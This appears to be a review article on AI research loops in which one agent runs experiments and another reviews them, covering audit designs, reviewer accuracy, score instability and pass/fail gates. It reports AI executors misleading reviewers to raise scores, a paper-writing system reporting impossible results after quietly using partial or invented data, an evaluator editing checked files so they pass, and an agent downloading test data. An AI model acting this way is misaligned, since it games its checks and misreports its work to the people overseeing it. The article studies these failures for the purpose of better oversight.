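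The executor sometimes ends a turn without a result. Early in the architecture study, the agent would declare a turn finished when it had only submitted a job. It also mistook waiting jobs for running ones and drew conclusions from them. The team fixed this with a small program that reported only whether a job was waiting, running or finished, which was more reliable than asking the agent to interpret the cluster's messages.

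A finished paper can hide such problems. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that tried to replicate work on sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into separate features. The draft received a strong score for its writing, but the run had duplicate result files, mismatched feature counts and many inactive features, and it lacked an important control.

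### From pilot results to broad claims

Executors often start with small experiments, and the results may not hold at a larger scale. In the architecture study, the agent found that turning off label smoothing, a setting that makes a classifier's predictions less confident, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 points. It kept the setting off for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. There, turning it back on improved accuracy by 0.30 points. The effects of several other choices also reversed, though differences between the two test procedures may explain part of the reversal. The agent retested its choices only after a person told it to.

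Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by assigning each piece of evidence one of five levels. From lowest to highest, these are an experiment that merely ran, a pilot signal, evidence ready for analysis, evidence ready for a paper, and an audited claim. In one project, a new way of altering training images looked promising in a CIFAR-10 pilot, but the system blocked any general claim because the larger experiments were missing.

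They also checked whether lessons from earlier trials changed what the system did later. Looking back through its files, they found eight clear cases, usually one iteration after the lesson was recorded and never more than three. The count leaves out lessons that the system recorded but did not use, so it can't show how often a recorded lesson changes later work.

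## How the reviewer is set up

An executor that drifts from the plan or overstates a result rarely reports doing so. Many loops therefore add a reviewer. What the reviewer can catch depends largely on which files it reads and what happens when it objects. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes these choices in unusual detail.

ARIS is an open-source system made up of more than 65 plain-text instruction files for coding agents. By default, the executor and the reviewer come from different model families, where a family is a group of models with a shared lineage or developer. Usually Claude is the executor and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is the reviewer. Yang and colleagues worry more about "plausible unsupported success" than about a loop that visibly breaks down. By this they mean a finished paper that looks convincing but makes claims that its evidence does not support.

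### One review cycle in ARIS

The executor first produces something to review, such as code, an experiment design or part of a paper. The reviewer scores it out of 10 against a fixed rubric and returns a list of action items, some of them critical. The executor then rewrites text, fixes code or runs new experiments. It must try at least two different remedies before recording an item as unresolved, and if these fail, a third model can offer a diagnosis.

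A convergence check then decides whether to start another round. The loop stops when the score is above 6 and the executor has resolved every critical item, or after four rounds regardless of the score. Users can change the score threshold and the round limit. The limit prevents an endless exchange, but a paper can leave the loop with a failing score. A copy of the loop's instructions in OpenSkillIndex's *Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep auto-review-loop* has a looser rule, under which either a score of 6 or a verdict containing a word such as "accept" is enough.

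Yang and colleagues documented one overnight run, which lasted about eight hours and included more than 20 experiments. The project page for ARIS gives the score after each round:

| Round | Score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | First draft |
| 1 | 6.5 | Fixed a mismatch between assumptions and model; softened claims |
| 2 | 6.8 | Added a validation on synthetic data; tightened the limitations |
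| 3 | 7.0 | Made a theorem self-contained; renamed conflicting symbols |
| 4 | 7.5 | Corrected the formatting; met the page limit |

The score passed 6 in the first round but the loop continued, so either critical items were still open or the user had set a stricter rule. The paper gained half a point from formatting in the last round, more than it had gained from the new validation in round 2, so the score evidently depends on presentation as well as evidence.

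The executor's instructions also tell it to choose reframing over a new experiment when either would answer an objection, and to skip any experiment that needs more than four hours of GPU time. Softening an unsupported claim does improve a paper, and the run did remove some claims that the evidence did not support, but the paper's score can rise without any new evidence. The developers call the scores "signals, not ground truth", since a loop that revises a paper to satisfy a reviewer will tend to end with a high score from that reviewer.

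### What the reviewer reads and remembers

In ARIS, the executor may tell the reviewer where the files are and what to assess, but it may not summarise them. A reviewer that starts from a summary judges the executor's account of the work and can inherit its mistakes. For example, an executor replaced Trehan and Chopra's planning method. Its summary would probably have presented the change as an efficiency gain, but a reviewer reading the code would have seen that the method had been replaced.

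The executor still chooses which files to point to, so it could leave out an unfavorable one. ARIS has a stricter setting, "nightmare", in which the reviewer searches the project directly. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) addresses the problem in every review. A model from one company audits the work of a model from another, and the audit software compiles the file list from the saved version of the project without relying on the executor's list.

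ARIS can give the reviewer three levels of access: the paper alone, the paper and its result files, or the whole repository, which also contains the code. In the bean example, a reviewer with only the paper would see that leaf width had a p-value of 0.002. One with the result files could check that number, and one with the whole repository could discover from the code that the executor had tested thirty leaf traits and reported the best one. ARIS gives reviewers only the paper by default when they comment on the writing, and opens the repository for audits. Yang and colleagues warn that repository access may send confidential code to an outside company.

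How well a reviewer catches false claims can depend heavily on whether it sees the underlying records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in a research system's reports. Their best auditor's score for finding them fell from 0.97 to 0.27 (1 is perfect) when it could not see the records behind the reports.

The reviewer in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) recomputed results with the research agent's own code. This can expose a misreported number but not a bug in the code, which will produce the same wrong number again. Catching the bug would take a separately written program or a careful reading of the original code.

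A reviewer can also start a fresh conversation each round or continue the earlier one. ARIS adopted fresh conversations after a reviewer in a continuing conversation raised a paper's score from 3 to 8. ARIS considers that score inflated and says the reviewer had begun defending its earlier criticism instead of judging the current draft. This is puzzling, because defending criticism should keep a score low. The reviewer may instead have rewarded the executor for following its advice. Some of the rise may have been deserved, but the project page does not report a fresh reviewer's score for the final draft.

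A reviewer that starts in a fresh conversation does not know what earlier reviewers asked for, so it can't easily tell whether the executor did it. The project page calls fresh conversations a hard rule, but the paper allows a reviewer to keep its memory when it is more important to confirm that earlier problems are gone than to keep the review independent.

### From code to claim to manuscript

Yang and colleagues found that a review conversation was not enough, because executors tried to raise their scores by misleading the reviewer. ARIS therefore has a separate three-stage audit.

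The experiment audit examines the evaluation code and its output for five kinds of problem:

- The "correct" answers came from a model instead of the dataset.
- The score uses a denominator that depends on the model's own predictions. For example, a model that answers only 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right could report 75% instead of 30%.
- A reported number does not match any output file.
- The write-up describes a measurement that the code never ran.
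- A claim goes beyond the datasets, random seeds or settings that the executor tested.

This audit issues warnings but does not halt the loop. A false alarm therefore can't end an overnight run, but the executor can spend hours building on a flawed experiment. If an experiment fails the audit, the next stage can't mark a claim based on it as fully supported until someone fixes the problem.

That next stage labels each claim supported, partially supported or invalidated by the evidence, and records the labels in a claim ledger. It is unclear how independent this judgement is. The project page describes all three stages as cross-model audits, but the paper's component inventory lists no reviewer for this one, which suggests that the executor's own model assigns the labels. If so, ARIS has no independent check when a result becomes a claim, although a later reviewer may still object.

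In the last stage, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares every number in the manuscript with the ledger and the raw results. It looks for arithmetic errors, settings that differ from those in the experiment files, and results that come only from the best random seed. These checks test whether the paper reports the experiments accurately, so a paper about a badly designed experiment could pass if its reporting is accurate.

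For papers that users intend to submit, ARIS can require that the manuscript audit and separate checks of the proofs and citations all pass before it labels the PDF "submission-ready".

### A reviewer written for each task

ARIS uses much the same review instructions for every project, while DiscoveryAgent, built by Queen and colleagues at Stanford, generates new ones for each run. An agent called the review designer reads the description of the data and the research task, then writes the reviewer's prompt. The prompt might stress evidence of cause and effect for a study of disease, or novelty for a search for biological mechanisms. This can direct the reviewer to faults that matter in a particular field. But the designer is also a language model, and if its prompt leaves out a common confound, the reviewer may miss it too.

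DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, and each round usually tests one hypothesis. A director agent sends tasks to other agents, which write code or search the literature. After a set number of tasks, the reviewer reads the round's report so far and comments on its novelty, rigour and direction. The director uses these comments when choosing the next task.

The reviewer does not take part in exploratory rounds, in which the director surveys the data without a hypothesis. Queen and colleagues wanted the system to explore without criticism, which makes sense because there is no hypothesis to reject yet. However, observations from these rounds help generate later hypotheses, so an early mistake can influence the rest of the search.

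In Queen and colleagues' main experiments, the director and the reviewer were the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer also worked from a report built on other agents' summaries, which ARIS tries to avoid. The team relied on separate audit agents outside the loop to read the complete record. These agents found that the system had downloaded the test data for its task during one run, and the team restarted from an earlier saved state with tighter controls.

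In another project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as related copies of one another because their names began with the same letters, such as CD, which undermined the round's conclusion. A reviewer that read only the report could not have caught either problem unless the report described it. Queen and colleagues did not systematically remove parts of the system to measure their effects, so nobody knows how much the reviewer inside the loop contributed.

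### Veto or advice

The reviewer in the scGPT search had a veto, whereas DiscoveryAgent's reviewer only gives advice. ARIS is in between, since its reviewer can prolong the loop by withholding a good score, but only for four rounds.

A reviewer with a veto can stop a false result that the executor would otherwise have successfully defended. It can also reject a true result, and Kendiukhov describes no way for a wrongly rejected branch to return. A reviewer that only gives advice is less likely to cause a true result to be discarded, but the executor can ignore the advice or respond by just changing the wording.

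Dong and Chen combine the two by limiting what a model may block. A person writes a numbered set of rules and marks some of them as blocking. Ordinary scripts first check things such as file formats and units, and no model can overrule a failed check. The auditor then reads the work. It can block only by citing a blocking rule, and its other comments are advice for people to read later. If the executor has not fixed a blocking problem after three rounds, a person decides. That person can also challenge a finding, which the auditor then reconsiders once. The executor can't challenge findings because it might persuade the auditor to drop them.

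The rules have to be precise for this to work. Dong and Chen tried two auditors on 30 artificial pieces of research, ten of which had no planted faults. GPT-5.1 blocked all 30. One rule required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry", and some numbers in the pieces without planted faults had units but no sources. The Claude auditor followed the rule's apparent intention and blocked none of those ten. Each auditor ran only once, and the two used different software set-ups, so the trial can't show that one company's models are stricter. It does show that a veto can become useless, because a program that blocked everything unread would have given the same verdicts as GPT-5.1.

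In a later test, Dong and Chen told a model to convert units before reporting that two numbers disagreed. The model used the correct conversion factor but made multiplication errors up to 20 times as large as the difference it was checking. A four-line script got the same comparison right every time, so they moved such comparisons from the auditor into the scripts.

### Reviewers and brainstormers

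Some two-agent loops have no adversarial reviewer. In the 141-hypothesis screen, the executor judged its own experiments. Kendiukhov paired it with a "brainstormer", which read all earlier results, looked for neglected areas and proposed two to four new hypotheses for the next iteration.

The brainstormer reviewed results to decide what to try next, whereas an adversarial reviewer looks for reasons a positive result might be wrong. A brainstormer can accept the result and propose a follow-up without looking for such reasons, so a whole series of experiments may rest on an unnoticed confound. Statistical controls can catch the error only if someone has included the right ones.

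The brainstormer in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* had more power because it also decided what happened to each branch. This makes the search efficient, since the agent that knows the results best directs it, but it also means the agent judges its own ideas. Fixed rules for ending branches and accepting positive results limited how far it could favour them.

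### The case for mixing model families

Yang and colleagues start from a deliberately strict assumption: "Any long-term task performed by a single agent is unreliable." They argue that a reviewer from a different model family than the executor will find weaknesses the executor did not anticipate, and so will be harder to game than a model reviewing its own work.

A reviewer may miss more errors when its model is similar to the executor's, because similar models may make the same mistakes. Suppose an executor makes 100 errors. If the reviewer misses one in five, whatever their cause, 20 get through. If it instead shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it misses those 50 and a fifth of the rest, so 60 get through.

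*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. Two related Meta models did so 97% of the time. Across many pairs, models with shared characteristics agreed more on their errors, which supports using an executor and a reviewer from different model families. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so mixing families may help less as models improve.

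*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models, the two families that ARIS usually pairs, on 46 difficult science questions. All four models in the comparison got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT and Claude chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is too small to measure the overlap precisely, but the results count against the ARIS developers' statement on their project page that the two families "don't share blind spots". Dong and Chen are more cautious, noting that leading models probably learn from much of the same public text.

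Another reason for mixing models is that they may favour their own writing. Dong and Chen cite experiments in which models recognised their own text and rated it more highly. They also cite later work showing that much of this preference reflected real differences in quality, and that only about half of the significant cases remained when tests concealed authorship.

A judge from the same model family as the agent can be stricter than judges from other developers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested an agent that maintains software documentation, using three judges from other developers and one from the agent's own. Of 1,121 statements, the same-family judge marked 164 as incorrect, while a majority of the other judges marked 57. The same-family judge also preferred the agent's work less often when comparing usefulness, though it was more favourable to the agent's repairs in another test.

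The rest of the argument for ARIS is an analogy with game theory. In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing which pays best. The payouts have fixed probabilities in the stochastic version, while in the adversarial version an opponent can set them to work against the gambler. Yang and colleagues compare self-review to the stochastic version and review by a model from another family to the adversarial one, which is harder to exploit.

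The analogy conflates the reviewer's model family with its role. A Claude reviewer can have instructions to attack Claude's work, and a GPT reviewer can be agreeable. A stricter reviewer does not necessarily make the research more accurate, since the executor may just learn what that reviewer accepts.

Yang and colleagues add that two-player games reach a Nash equilibrium more efficiently than games with more players. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. But a review loop could reach an equilibrium in which the executor writes polished papers and the reviewer approves them. Yang and colleagues call their argument a "design analogy" and acknowledge that they have not proved a result about ARIS.

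The paper also acknowledges practical limits. The audits can miss errors and fabrications, and too many rounds can make a manuscript worse. If the reviewer keeps demanding a particular method, the loop may adapt the research to that preference. The overnight run was a single case, so it can't show that mixing model families caused the improvement. The paper recommends mixing but does not require it. A later copy of the instructions, in Public Agent Wiki's *auto-review-loop skill (ARIS) (part 2)*, does tell the loop to reject pairs from the same family.

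Mixing model families is a sensible precaution when a second model is available, but its benefit in a research loop is unknown. Yang and colleagues have outlined an experiment that could measure it, using at least 12 draft papers and equal computing budgets. It would compare a model that criticises its own work, a same-model pair for each of two models, and a mixed pair with the roles assigned both ways. Without both same-model pairs, a mixed pair might look better only because one of the models is a better reviewer. Three people would rate the results without knowing which set-up had produced them. As of the May 2026 paper, the team had not run the experiment.

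## How many errors AI reviewers catch

Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer catches only if they know where the errors are. They can plant errors in finished work, or have people examine the work the AI reviewed and compare the findings. They also need work without errors, to see how often the reviewer raises a false alarm.

Many studies instead measure how helpful a review is, or how closely its score matches human scores. Both are easier to measure, but a reviewer can write helpful comments and still approve a false claim.

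### With and without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a correctly evaluated program could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported scores above this limit in five of its 20 runs, including three of 100%. In these runs it had often used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. A reviewer who read only the paper would have had little chance of discovering the problem.

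Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI auditor could detect four flaws:

- choosing easy benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare methods
- data leakage, where the program trains on data meant for testing
- metric misuse, such as reporting only the most flattering measure
- post-hoc selection, where the system tries many methods on the test data and reports only the best

For each flaw, the team collected 200 projects, half of which had it. The systems rarely or never produced some flaws, such as leakage, so the team planted those by hand. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

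| Flaw | Flawed projects caught: paper alone | Flawed projects caught: with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged: paper alone | Sound projects wrongly flagged: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

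The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Queen and colleagues found a similar gap when they hid the underlying records from their auditor. Post-hoc selection was the hardest flaw to catch even with everything available, which is a problem for loops that run hundreds of experiments and report a few.

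False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 projects have a flaw. At its overall detection and false-alarm rates with access to logs and code, the auditor would flag about 8 of the flawed projects and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its objections would be wrong. If it had a veto, the loop would lose those 27 sound results as well as stopping the 8 flawed ones.

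Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model even in 2025, and current models would probably do better. But its instructions named the flaw to look for, which a reviewer in a real loop is seldom told. The finding that seeing the records helps is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, let the reviewer run the code as well as read it. Their system, MechEvalAgent, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate 30 projects on how language models work internally. Ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate published research, ten were an agent's explorations of open questions, and ten were written by people.

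MechEvalAgent used a checklist that included whether the code runs and whether the conclusions follow from the results. It also repeated the experiments without seeing the original report and tested whether the findings held for new models or data. One human expert evaluated each project with the same checklist. MechEvalAgent found 67 (77%) of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported 51 others that they had not.

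In one project, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 but used only the first 20 examples, without saying so. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset, as the instructions required, and got 0.72. The human expert did not notice a problem. In another project, only the human noticed that a figure presented as an average over several tasks came from only one.

Some of the 51 extra failures are probably false alarms. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and the team counted a failure if any run reported one, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. The three experts rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they all co-wrote the paper.

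MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the team removed its access to the code or its ability to run code. Part of this drop was inevitable, because an evaluator can't tell whether a result replicates without running the code. Agreement was lower than the roughly 50% expected from random "pass" or "fail" answers because MechEvalAgent tended to answer "fail".

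Letting a reviewer run code also lets it change the code. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

### Reviewers inside a working loop

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a working loop, so the evidence is what the reviewer found and what changed as a result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) reports both for five consecutive runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question, ran the study and wrote a paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the draft with access to all the records.

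The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every draft. It made 40 findings (one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor). The most important ones concerned interpretation. For example, one abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.

The critical finding came in run 018. The study tested whether embeddings computed from satellite images help to match wetlands with similar flooding patterns. Adding the embeddings to the agent's existing data on terrain, surface water and drainage seemed to improve the matches. But shuffling the embeddings or changing the random seed, which the agent had planned as control tests, changed the results just as much.

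Before seeing any results, the agent wrote a rule about how to qualify its claim, but it then reported the improvement in its abstract without that qualification. After the review, the agent changed its main result to "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". Every number in the first version was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have approved it.

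The agent accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part. This could mean that the findings were good or that the agent was agreeable. The reviewer did not check the final versions, and the study did not count the errors the reviewer missed.

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, tried removing reviewers. Their system ran psychology experiments online with 288 human participants and wrote three papers, with reviewer agents at several stages. The team removed the reviewer from one stage at a time and reran a study three times for each:

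| Stage without a reviewer | Complete failures | Partial failures |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the methods | 1 of 3 | none reported |
| Analysing the data | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Making the figures | none reported | 2 of 3 |
| Writing the paper | 1 of 3 | none reported |

Papers missing sections, tables or figures counted as partial failures. Some completed papers were also worse. Without the analysis reviewer, for instance, the system used data from far fewer participants and ran several separate regressions where a single nested model would have been more suitable.

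These numbers are too small to show much. Three of the 12 runs failed completely. The team reran one study five times with all the reviewers in place and reported no failures, but a system that fails a quarter of the time would get through five runs without a failure about one time in four. Several authors also work for Explore Science, which owns the system.

The experiment mainly shows that reviewers may help a system finish its work. The reviewers missed some errors in the original three papers. Human experts found that one paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections and treated two perfectly correlated quantities as independent.

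### Useful comments and false claims

AI reviewers do best in studies that judge the quality of their reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard service for feedback before publication. The service paid experts well for detailed, constructive reviews, and most authors rated the reviews highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the human ones. Former journal editors also judged a sample without knowing which reviews came from AI.

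The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no made-up sources and contained incorrect claims about a third as often. King and Worthington also mention two earlier comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

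The low rate of incorrect claims means that the AI reviewer's objections were usually right. We can't tell from this rate how many of the papers' errors the reviewer missed, because nobody had a list of the errors. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

*CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project page for a reviewing tool, reports that the tool had a precision of 95.5% on a benchmark of 78 papers, meaning that almost all of its comments counted as correct. Two other public tools scored below 60%, but they made 11.1 and 18.6 comments per paper, compared with 4.7 for the CMU tool. A reviewer that makes only a few safe comments can have high precision and still miss most of the problems.

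*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on 145 planted errors. Both caught only a small fraction when given ordinary instructions for reviewing a paper. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the work roughly doubled the number they caught. They did worse when they were given the paper's figures.

Both models are much weaker than the one King and Worthington used, so the low catch rate may not apply to current reviewers. The effect of a single sentence is still useful for anyone building a loop to know. A model asked for a review may write something that looks like a good review without checking whether the claims are true.

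Newer models seem to find more problems. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared reviews by two versions of Claude Opus, 4.6 from February 2026 and 5.5 from September. After another model rewrote the reviews in a neutral format, the newer version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's, so the newer version raised many more valid points. The check can't show how many of these points would change a paper's conclusions.

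### Unstable scores

Many loops also use the reviewer's score to decide when to stop or what to keep, but scores are less reliable than comments.

Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, with a 3 or 4 meaning accept. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. In both comparisons, the newer model accepted no paper that the older one had rejected.

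Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not help. On a smaller set, the two versions of Opus then differed by 79 percentage points.

The two versions agreed much more closely on which papers were stronger. When Guo asked them to place 57 other papers on a scale from weakest to strongest, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Opus 5.5 also seemed to predict human opinion at least as well as another human. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer, though the margin of error on the difference is wide.

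Guo suggests using these models to find possible problems and rank papers, while people decide how much each problem matters. Models that notice the same problem can still rate a paper differently. For example, four models all noticed the same discrepancy between an award-winning paper's abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

Replacing the reviewer's model in a research loop can therefore change the standard for passing, even if the threshold stays the same. If a search switched its reviewer from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 halfway through, the new reviewer could reject hypotheses that the old one would have passed.

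Models from different companies disagree too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Sonnet did so for 17% and Claude Haiku for 7%. The conference had accepted 27.4% of submissions. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so some pairs agreed little about which papers were better.

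Scores also vary when the same model reviews the same paper again. In a University of Auckland study by Zongrui Yang and others, models reviewed 200 papers ten times each. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. This account comes from Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), and the study is almost certainly *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), which Guo cites on variation between runs.

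That figure is less bad than it sounds, because even a reviewer that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). Depending on the model, the scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Differences this small matter mainly for work close to the threshold, and the change between model versions is a much bigger problem.

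Consistency does not make a reviewer accurate either. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used AI judges to grade research by other agents against pass/fail criteria. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four of its runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the stricter decisions, GPT-6 Astra's results were identical across runs only because it never passed a submission.

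### Errors that the executor and reviewer share

Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose an executor makes 1,000 errors and each reviewer misses 20% of them. One reviewer leaves 200 errors. If the reviewers miss errors independently, two leave 40 and three leave 8, because 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.008.

Now suppose that 100 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that all the models share. Each reviewer misses those 100, plus one in nine of the other 900, which again adds up to 200. Two reviewers now leave 111 errors and three leave 101. Testing a single reviewer would show a 20% miss rate in both cases, so you can't tell from that test how many more errors a second or third reviewer would catch.

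Reviewers could catch fewer errors in a real loop than in tests with planted errors. People usually plant errors that they know how to recognise. In a real loop, the executor, itself a language model, has already missed the errors it leaves in its work, and a similar model may miss them too. None of the experiments above measured this difference.

One remedy is to have the reviewer repeat the work in a different way. MechEvalAgent found the unexplained choice of 20 examples because it followed the instructions itself and got a different result from the original 0.66. Rerunning the original code would have given 0.66 again. Repeating the work does not help if both agents misunderstand the instructions in the same way. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof without relying on a language model's judgement, but most experimental claims have no equivalent check.

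### Learning to satisfy the reviewer

A paper's score can rise without any new evidence, as it did when the ARIS run corrected its formatting. A paper can also pass by chance, even if the executor fixes nothing and the reviewer is unbiased. Suppose scores vary enough that a weak paper has a 10% chance of passing in any round. Over four rounds, the limit in ARIS, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Over twenty rounds, it is 88%.

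The executor can also learn what raises the reviewer's scores. According to Guo, *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that confident wording raises AI review scores. In that study, Claude Opus 5 reworded papers from a sample of 504 conference submissions, and six other models reviewed them. An executor that tried different wordings and kept whichever scored best could end up writing more confidently without having better evidence. Luo and colleagues point out that authors can also manipulate AI reviewers deliberately.

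Some systems have a scorer that rewards the wrong thing from the start. Luo and colleagues tested the scorers that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist use to choose which experiment to develop or report. They gave each scorer five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. A careful researcher would use the validation data to choose and keep the test data for a final check.

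The team then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist's scorer, which had never chosen that experiment before, now chose it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's scorer chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. An executor whose work is judged by such a scorer benefits from any good test result, even one that arose by chance.

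Guo removed the passages about limitations or negative results from 21 papers and compared the scores with those of versions missing the same amount of background text. The papers' estimated rank, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by about one point on average, which is too small to distinguish from no change. An executor would therefore gain little from hiding a paper's limitations from these reviewers.

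Each of these experiments covered a single choice or revision. To measure how far an executor drifts towards pleasing its reviewer, researchers would have to follow a loop over many rounds and compare the reviewer's scores with those of a judge whose scores the executor never sees.

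## How pass/fail gates work

AI reviewers' scores vary from run to run, and confident wording can raise them. A gate avoids both problems if it compares a number computed from the data with a fixed threshold. Most loops require a result to meet several such conditions.

Long (2026), in *AI-Supervisor*, writes a set of conditions as a product. Each condition equals 1 if the result meets it and 0 if not, so a set of five is:

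G = c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅

The result passes only if G is 1. Failing any one condition makes G zero, so an excellent score on another can't make up for it, as it could if the scores were averaged. The scGPT search applied this rule to its five gates.

### Requiring every condition

Adding a condition can only reduce the number of hypotheses that pass, and it removes true ones as well as false ones. How many it removes depends on how much the conditions overlap.

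In an invented example, a loop tests 1,000 false hypotheses and 1,000 true ones. Each of five conditions, applied alone, passes 100 of the false hypotheses and 900 of the true ones.

| | One condition alone | All five, independent | All five, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that pass | 100 | 0.01 | 80 |
| True hypotheses that pass | 900 | 590 | 824 |

If a gate has five independent conditions, and each passes 10% of false hypotheses and 90% of true ones, a false hypothesis passes all five with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A true hypothesis passes with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The gate therefore rejects nearly all the false hypotheses, but also about 41% of the true ones.

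In the overlapping case, 80 of the false hypotheses share a confound that satisfies every condition, and 80 of the true hypotheses describe effects too weak to satisfy any. The remaining errors are independent. The loop now keeps more of the true hypotheses, but 80 false ones pass instead of almost none. As with reviewers that share blind spots, testing the conditions one at a time would not reveal whether their errors overlap.

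A new condition therefore helps most if it fails for different reasons from the others. The random and donor holdouts in the scGPT search seem to overlap a lot. H65, the blood-development hypothesis, scored almost the same on both, so the second holdout added almost nothing on that panel.

### What each measure can miss

Kendiukhov describes trustworthiness as the fraction of original neighbours that a simplified map keeps, but cites a paper by Venna and Kaski whose formula instead penalises false neighbours, which are points that are close on the map but not in the original data:

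T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ(r − k)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of nearest neighbours considered for each. The sum covers every false neighbour, and r is its rank by distance in the original data. If k is 10, a point that was originally the 50th nearest but is among the ten nearest in the map adds 40 to the sum. A perfect map scores 1, and a random arrangement scores about 0.5 when k is small compared with n. If Kendiukhov used this formula, the threshold of 0.80 is less strict than it would be on a scale where a random arrangement scored 0.

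A map can also score close to 1 without showing any biology, for example by faithfully reproducing differences between the laboratories that prepared the cells.

Holdout correlation tests the biology, but a map that separates the major lineages can score well even if it mixes up close relatives. The correlation also does not show whether a simpler method would have done just as well.

The blocked-permutation test checks whether chance could explain the match after accounting for donor and tissue. Its p-value is a poor measure of effect size. With 10,000 independent observations, for example, a correlation of only 0.05 has a p-value below one in a million. The test also can't rule out a confound that varies within a single donor and tissue.

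A result can score well on all three measures and still do worse than a standard method. Another hypothesis in the scGPT search, H38, concerned communication between cells. On its first external dataset, it had a trustworthiness of 0.937, a correlation of 0.909 and a p-value of 0.0005. But a two-dimensional principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, had a correlation 0.074 higher. H38 was also required to beat this baseline, so it failed. The five gates that H65 passed include no such comparison.

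### The lung panel

Kendiukhov also tested the blood-development map on a small, separate set of lung data and on a much larger Tabula Sapiens panel of 616 anchors from 27 tissues. The larger panel excluded every cell used in the internal panel.

| Gate | Required | Lung panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | at least 0.80 | 0.617 (fails) | 0.985 |
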